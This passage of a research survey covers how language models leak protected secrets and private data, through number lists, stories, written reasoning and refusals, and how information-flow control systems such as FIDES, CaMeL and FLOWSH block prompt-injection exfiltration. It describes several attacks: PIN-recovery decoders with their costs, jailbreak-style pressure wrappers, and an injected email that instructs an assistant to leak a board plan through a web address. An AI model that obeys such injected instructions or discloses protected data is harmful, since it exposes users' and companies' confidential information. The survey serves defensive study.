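One possible reason is that Qwen3-8B's output was biased towards its PIN rather than away from it. About 2% of its lists contained the exact PIN, although a fair list would include a given even number only 0.2% of the time and three of the four PINs were odd. When the task was to invent software identifiers, about 56% of the outputs copied the PIN. For a model with that bias, an instruction to ignore the secret pushes the output back towards normal. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since the share of lists with an exact copy stayed at 2–4% under all four instructions. The stricter wordings were also about keeping the password from influencing the numbers, whereas the formal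 policy in the other study was mostly about guarding the value.

Specific rules can also reduce plain disclosure. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models the records of three invented people and a rule against sharing one person's data with another. A user then stated a wrong value for a detail in someone else's record and asked the model to correct it. Qwen3 32B supplied the right value in 66% of cases, but in only 21% when the rule also forbade confirming or correcting details. The same addition lowered the rate for the Swiss model Apertus 70B only from 95% to 88%.

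### Secrets in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Products often hide this text, but some display it, and it may remain in logs. An attacker who can read it hardly needs a decoder, because the model often states the secret there.

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models a user's profile and told them to use placeholders such as "<name>" in their reasoning instead of real details. Seven of the eight models used a placeholder in at most about 1% of cases. Their reasoning contained real personal data in 19% to 78% of cases. Usually the model had recalled the fact in question, for example by writing out the user's age while deciding whether to share it. The researchers compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant.

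On average, 5.55% of answers contained text from the model's reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, when the researchers used a prompt injection to extract the reasoning, they obtained at least one private detail that they could not get by extracting the prompt. Longer reasoning made the answers more careful but put more private data in the reasoning.

More recent models have the same problem. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, between 3% and 49% of replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer, depending on the model. Qwen3 8B leaked protected data in 55% of its answers with reasoning off and 42% with it on, but with reasoning on, 65% of its replies leaked data in the reasoning, the answer or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) also reports that written reasoning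 increases leakage, and that none of the filters it compared worked best on every model.

A refusal can be informative even when the model's reasoning is hidden. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't, and it answered "no" for most people without one. If half of the people in the records have a diagnosis, a refusal means a 75% chance that the person has one. Refusing every such question would reveal nothing, but the model checked the record first and refused more often when it found a diagnosis, much as Sonnet avoided lighthouses only when the lighthouse was the secret.

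*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes tests in which models leaked a protected value in 52 of 895 final answers. In 27 of those 52, the model quoted the value while refusing to share it.

Training can reduce how much private information models reveal in their reasoning. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using bullet points or imitating Albert Einstein. None of the training examples concerned privacy. This training, combined with separate settings for reasoning and answering, raised the models' privacy scores by about 22 percentage points on average and 51.9 at most, but sometimes made the models less useful. Green and colleagues found the same trade-off when they replaced private details in the reasoning with placeholders before the model answered. Privacy scores rose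 by 3 points on average, and usefulness fell by 8.

### What each attack needs

The attacks differ greatly in how much access and preparation they require.

| Attack | Access | Preparation | Text from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit number, Opus 4.6 | The same model's public service | 200,000 queries, about $5,000 | Four lists of 100 numbers |
| Secret word | Any capable model as reader | None | One or two stories |
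| Four-digit PIN, Qwen3-8B | The model's weights and roughly the wording of its prompt | Tuning on 12 practice PINs | About 20 lists |
| Private data in reasoning | The reasoning text | None | One reply |

The attacker pays to prepare the first attack only once, because a decoder trained on Opus 4.6 would work on anyone's assistant that runs the same model. Only the company that provides the model would see the training queries. Attacking shorter secrets costs much less. Fairoze and colleagues put the minimum cost for two digits at $53.68 for Opus and $2.91 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The attacker must also know the secret's length and persuade an assistant to send a stranger several hundred random numbers, which a watchful user might find odd.

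The attack on Qwen3-8B needs no trained decoder because the attacker runs a copy of the model. The attacker inserts each candidate PIN into the prompt and calculates how likely the model would be to write the observed lists. The researchers first removed every list that contained the PIN or a close variant. With about 20 lists, the attack recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly and placed 36 of the 50 among its top five guesses. It recovered one of six PINs on another small model and none of six on a third.

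*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* describes an intermediate approach that uses harmless queries and a weaker stand-in for the target model. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time on models that handle both images and text when the attacker could see only their outputs, and its success rate rose with the number of queries.

None of these methods would be much use to an attacker in a case like EchoLeak, because a decoder for four-digit numbers can't recover other kinds of secrets, such as an unannounced pregnancy. They suit an attacker who already knows that an assistant holds a PIN and has failed to get it by asking.

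The simplest defence is to give the model few choices about what to write. When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes instead of stories, Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of 15 secret words, and the reader identified the secret no better than chance. Qwen3-8B's lists also revealed nothing about the secret when they contained only numbers from 1 to 10. But most useful work requires more varied output.

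Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to write a protected number exactly as often as any other. This is feasible in principle for a PIN because the possible values are known. For a secret in ordinary language, nobody can list everything the model would have to treat normally, and the researchers say it is unclear how to train for that.

Another option is to add random noise when a model chooses digits. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, moderate noise reduced the number of recovered PINs from four of six to one, and stronger noise reduced it to none, with a modest loss in how well the model predicted ordinary text. However, the test without noise ran the model at higher numerical precision, so the noise may not explain the whole reduction.

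## Confidentiality labels enforced outside the model

The defences in the previous section leave the secret in the model's context and try to keep it from affecting what the model writes. A company can also set rules about who may receive which information. Researchers have proposed enforcing these rules by training or instructing the model to apply them itself, or by keeping labels in ordinary software that checks each action before it takes effect, whatever the model has written.

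### Asking the model to apply the rules

In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) call the first approach "sensitivity awareness". A sensitivity-aware model gives information to people entitled to it and refuses everyone else. To test models for this, they invented a company with 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained six employees' records and two rules: people may see their own data, and only the personnel department or an employee's supervisor may see anyone else's. Seven models answered three sets of 3,500 questions.

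Some users falsely claimed to be the employee whose salary they wanted to know, and wrote the claim in the style of the prompt's own instructions. The table shows how often five of the models responded correctly.

| Model | Authorised requests | Unauthorised requests | False identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95.5% | 65.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 57.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
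| R1-Qwen 32B | 94.6% | 34.5% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 24.1% | 45.3% |

Llama 3.3 did best on authorised requests mainly because it gave the data to almost anyone who asked. A refusal counted as correct only if it used the exact wording the prompt required, which probably lowered some scores. GPT-4o mini often got the format or the facts wrong, but the other models' failures on unauthorised requests were mostly leaks.

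*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler rule. In each of 500 scenarios, the prompt contained a secret, such as the key ingredient of a dish, and an instruction to reveal it only to a user who gave a certain password. Twelve models each answered one user who gave the password and one who didn't.

The researchers then pressured the models by wrapping the same requests in a fixed text. In it, they told the model to fulfil every request, denied that passwords controlled access, and presented the conversation as hypothetical and fictional.

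| Model | Withheld without password | Withheld under pressure | Revealed with password | Revealed under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 83.4% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 100% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 97.8% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4% | 15.0% | 92.6% | 90.0% |

Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3 revealed most of the secrets, while GPT-4o revealed none but refused most users who had the password. The scoring counted only exact matches, so it would miss reworded secrets. Letting models reason before answering did not reliably help, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote the password in its reasoning but left it out of its answer.

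GPT-4o withheld every secret in this test but refused only 57.6% of unauthorised requests for employee data. The employee test was probably harder because the model had to work out who was asking and how that person was related to one of six employees.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better. But a persistent attacker can exploit even a low failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 2.2% of the time under pressure. If each new wording had an independent 2.2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 wordings would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

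A few lines of ordinary code can check a password, and users can't persuade that code to accept a wrong one. Sam and colleagues recommend leaving the check to external software, and perhaps giving models no access to confidential information.

### The case for relying on the model

Fazlija and colleagues argue that ordinary filters are not enough, because many files mix sensitive and harmless material. Their example is a personnel document with job descriptions, office addresses and performance reports. Blocking the whole document hides the addresses from everyone, while allowing it shows each manager the performance reports on other managers' staff.

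They also argue that a model can work out what a filter withheld. Suppose an employee in a team of two is allowed to see the team's total pay, $150,000, and knows that her own salary is $70,000. Her colleague must earn $80,000, even if the software has hidden that figure. A model that understood why the figure was hidden might decline to give her the total, or at least not do the subtraction for her.

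The objection about mixed documents applies to labels on whole files, but software can also label individual paragraphs or database fields. Inference is a harder problem for labels, because facts that are harmless individually may together reveal something sensitive. The employee benchmark provides no evidence that models solve this problem, because it tested only requests for facts already in the prompt. Fazlija and colleagues concede that database access controls could in theory handle such data, and they want sensitivity awareness to complement these controls, not replace them.

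Training a model might work better than instructing it. In one earlier attempt, SudoLM, developers trained a model to give sensitive answers only when the prompt contained a fixed key. SudoLM could separate public from private knowledge, but it couldn't give each manager access to information about a different set of employees.

### How information-flow control works

The main proposal for keeping the rules in software is information-flow control, a technique much older than language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to AI assistants in three steps:

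1. Label each item. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the item. A trust label records whether it came from a trusted source or from one that an attacker could have influenced.
2. Combine the labels. Text derived from several items takes the strictest label of each kind. Only people who may read every source may read the result, and the result is trusted only if every source is.
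3. Check each action. Before the assistant sends a message or changes anything, the software compares the labels with a rule.

If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, the combining rule for text z derived from x and y is

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carl may read x, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read y, only Ben and Carl may read anything derived from both. The software usually can't determine which parts of the context affected a model's answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of everything in the context.

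Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The confidentiality rule lets information out only if every recipient may read it. The trust rule allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. A company can require both, or allow an action that satisfies either. Requiring only one lets an employee deliberately send a confidential file to an outside lawyer, as long as no untrusted text is in the model's context.

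### An outsider's email and a board plan

Suppose Dana, a finance manager, asks her assistant what to prepare for Thursday. The assistant retrieves the canteen menu, a board plan to close a factory, and an email from Vera, who works elsewhere.

| Item | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vera's email | Vera and Dana | Untrusted |
| Board plan | Dana, the chair and the finance director | Trusted |
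| Canteen menu | Anyone | Trusted |
| Everything together | Dana | Untrusted |

Vera's email contains an instruction like the one in EchoLeak, to put the most sensitive item into a web address on her server. The model selects the board plan and generates a request to that address. The confidentiality rule blocks the request because Vera is not allowed to read text derived from all three items. The trust rule also blocks it, because Vera's untrusted email was in the context when the model generated the request.

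If the model had mistakenly ranked the menu first, the software would have blocked that request too. Neither rule uses the model's ranking, so a model with better judgment would not help Vera.

Each rule can also block a leak that the other would allow. If someone had wrongly marked the board plan as readable by anyone, both Vera and Dana would be allowed to read the combined text, and the confidentiality rule would let it out. The trust rule would still block the request because Vera is an outsider, which doesn't depend on anyone judging how sensitive the plan is. If Vera had instead broken into a colleague's account, so that her email counted as trusted, the confidentiality rule would still stop the plan from reaching her server.

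These rules cause difficulty when Dana asks the assistant to tell Vera that Thursday suits her. The reply comes from the same context, so the software must block it or ask Dana for approval.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues built Microsoft's FIDES, which reduces this problem by hiding text from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores it under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can then tell a tool to forward "email 1" without reading the email.

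If the task requires reading the email, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer under another name with the combined labels. The planning model can also query it for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the email contains a meeting request. A company may decide to trust such an answer because one word can't contain an attacker's instructions.

If Dana asked only for the reply to Vera, the planning model could write it without seeing the text of Vera's email or opening the board plan, and the software would let the reply through.

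Google DeepMind's CaMeL also separates planning from reading. One model turns the user's request into a short Python program, and another processes the untrusted data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this division in both systems to a 2023 proposal by Willison. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the software that runs CaMeL's program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every tool call.

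Both teams' systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks as "comparatively modest".

In the FIDES tests, which used GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant. Hiding text without checking actions cut this to 21, and no attack succeeded against any assistant that checked actions. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

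| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the assistant completed 84% of tasks without protection and 50% with FIDES. Some of these failures were intended by design, because many banking tasks told the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule exists to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden items. With o1, a reasoning model, the assistant completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES instead of 41%.

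The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive with the wrong trust label. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but not how often a company would label its data correctly.

FIDES does not prevent every leak. If an assistant emails the lawyers only when a file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees that the email was sent learns that the file mentions one. An injection can also corrupt a summary without triggering any forbidden action.

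The checks must also cover every channel through which data can leave. FIDES treated answers to the user as harmless and checked only tool calls, but in EchoLeak the data left through an image in an answer. Costa and colleagues note that the software can check answers as well. *SPA* (2026), a later design that carries labels from one request to the next, checks each item before displaying it.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to assistants that run commands on a computer. Predicting what a command will do is hard, so FLOWSH monitors which files and websites the command uses. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and it blocks forbidden network requests before they leave. It also stores each file's labels with the file, so they still apply the next day.

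No attack succeeded in 19 test cases, even when the researchers let the attacker control everything the model wrote after the injection. They also compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that requested approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On office-type tasks, FLOWSH made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a programming benchmark, it made 22.5 times fewer requests, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. Fewer requests may also make people more careful with each one. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

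### Who assigns the labels

Software can derive some labels without judging what a text is about. In the FIDES tests, an email's permitted readers were its sender and recipients. A company can take a file's permitted readers from its existing access settings, but these often give too many people access. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts worry about how much they can see. If a layoff list is in a folder open to all staff, a label copied from the folder will let any employee read the list.

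Other labels require someone to decide how confidential the content is. If a model decides, its mistakes carry over into the labels. The filter in the earlier redaction example missed five of 100 sensitive documents, and even perfect enforcement would not protect those five.

Using a model to assign labels is still safer than asking it to judge sensitivity at the moment of disclosure. The model can label the board plan before any outsider's email is in the context, so Vera cannot influence it. Staff can also review and correct the labels before anyone attacks.

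According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), a planned Microsoft control will keep files and emails out of answers from the company's Cowork assistant if automatic classification has already identified them as sensitive, even if nobody has labelled them. Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027. Any item the classifier misses would presumably remain available to the assistant.

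*APPA* (2026) can work with tools that have only some of their labels, so a company can start using it before labelling everything. Its software, not the model, determines what the assistant has authority to do. Its guarantees cover only the labels that the company has established.

### When labels spread

Strict labels tend to spread. If an assistant reads one salary while preparing a report, the whole report becomes confidential, and so does anything else the assistant writes from the same context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data can end up with every label, which defeats the labels' purpose.

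Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in groups of AI agents that pass information to one another (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). In tasks of 20 steps, they measured the share of steps that involved a high-sensitivity label. When four steps introduced sensitive data, this share was about five percentage points higher if the agents communicated through a central coordinator than if they communicated directly.

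Giving the sensitive steps to particular agents reduced the spread of labels. Using more agents also did, but this could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement could fully prevent the spread. The simulation didn't include a language model or real work, so it doesn't show how many tasks would fail.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need safe ways to lower labels. For example, a person might check that a summary of the board plan doesn't mention the factory, then approve it for all staff. This check is another sensitivity judgment, and a model making it could be wrong or follow an injected instruction.

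*Sightline* (2026) uses a narrower judgment, estimating which inputs influenced an action so that the software can drop the labels of the others. In its tests, no attack got past a trust rule, but the method kept the labels on almost all, but not all, of the attack-related inputs. A company using it would have fewer blocked tasks but would rely partly on an estimate.

### Microsoft's labels and the Copilot fault

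Microsoft's customers already use labels with Copilot in a simpler way. An employee or administrator marks a document or email "Confidential", and a data loss prevention (DLP) rule is meant to keep Copilot from processing anything with that mark, so even the person who wrote a confidential contract can't ask Copilot to summarize it. The rule does not track where information goes after a model reads it.

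The exclusion failed in early 2026. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first noticed the problem on 21 January. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was still monitoring the fix on 19 February, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*.

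Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement to The Stack that also appears in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026). Microsoft said that Copilot Chat could return content from labelled emails the user had written, but that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It did not answer The Stack's question about whether Copilot had sent any data outside the affected organisations.

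If Microsoft's account is right, the direct harm was small, because people saw only emails they had written themselves. But the fault also exposed those emails to any prompt injection in the same context. No one is known to have exploited this.

The fault in Microsoft's code let through labelled emails in two folders until the company fixed it. Office365ITPros points out that checking the Sent Items folder looks like an easy test, and Microsoft can now run it before every update. By contrast, a model that wrongly reveals a secret in 2% of cases has no single faulty line to correct. But one mistake in shared software can remove the same protection from many companies at once.

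Microsoft has also introduced a setting that stops Copilot from basing its answers on external or untrusted emails (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). It was in preview in August 2026 and off by default. If this setting and the confidentiality rule both worked, neither Vera's email nor the board plan would reach the model, but Dana couldn't ask Copilot about either.

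### What a label tells a thief

Readable labels can show a thief where to look, just as a stolen list of flagged documents can. Fazlija and colleagues define information as more sensitive the fewer people may have it. A thief who can read the labels could sort a company's files by number of permitted readers, fewest first, and would probably find the board plan near the top. Malware like the Nx script could do this with fixed code instead of a model if it could read the labels on a victim's machine.

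Encrypting the files would limit what an attacker could steal, and keeping the labels in a separate, protected system would hide which files are sensitive. The model rarely needs to see the labels, since other software enforces them.

A refusal can reveal a confidentiality label even when the labels are hidden. After Microsoft's fix, Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose its content because it was marked as sensitive. This did no harm, because the person asking had written the email. But someone with access to another employee's Copilot could try a list of possible code names and learn which ones appear in confidential messages. Copilot would reveal less if it answered as though it had found nothing, although an employee looking for her own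 email might then think it was lost.
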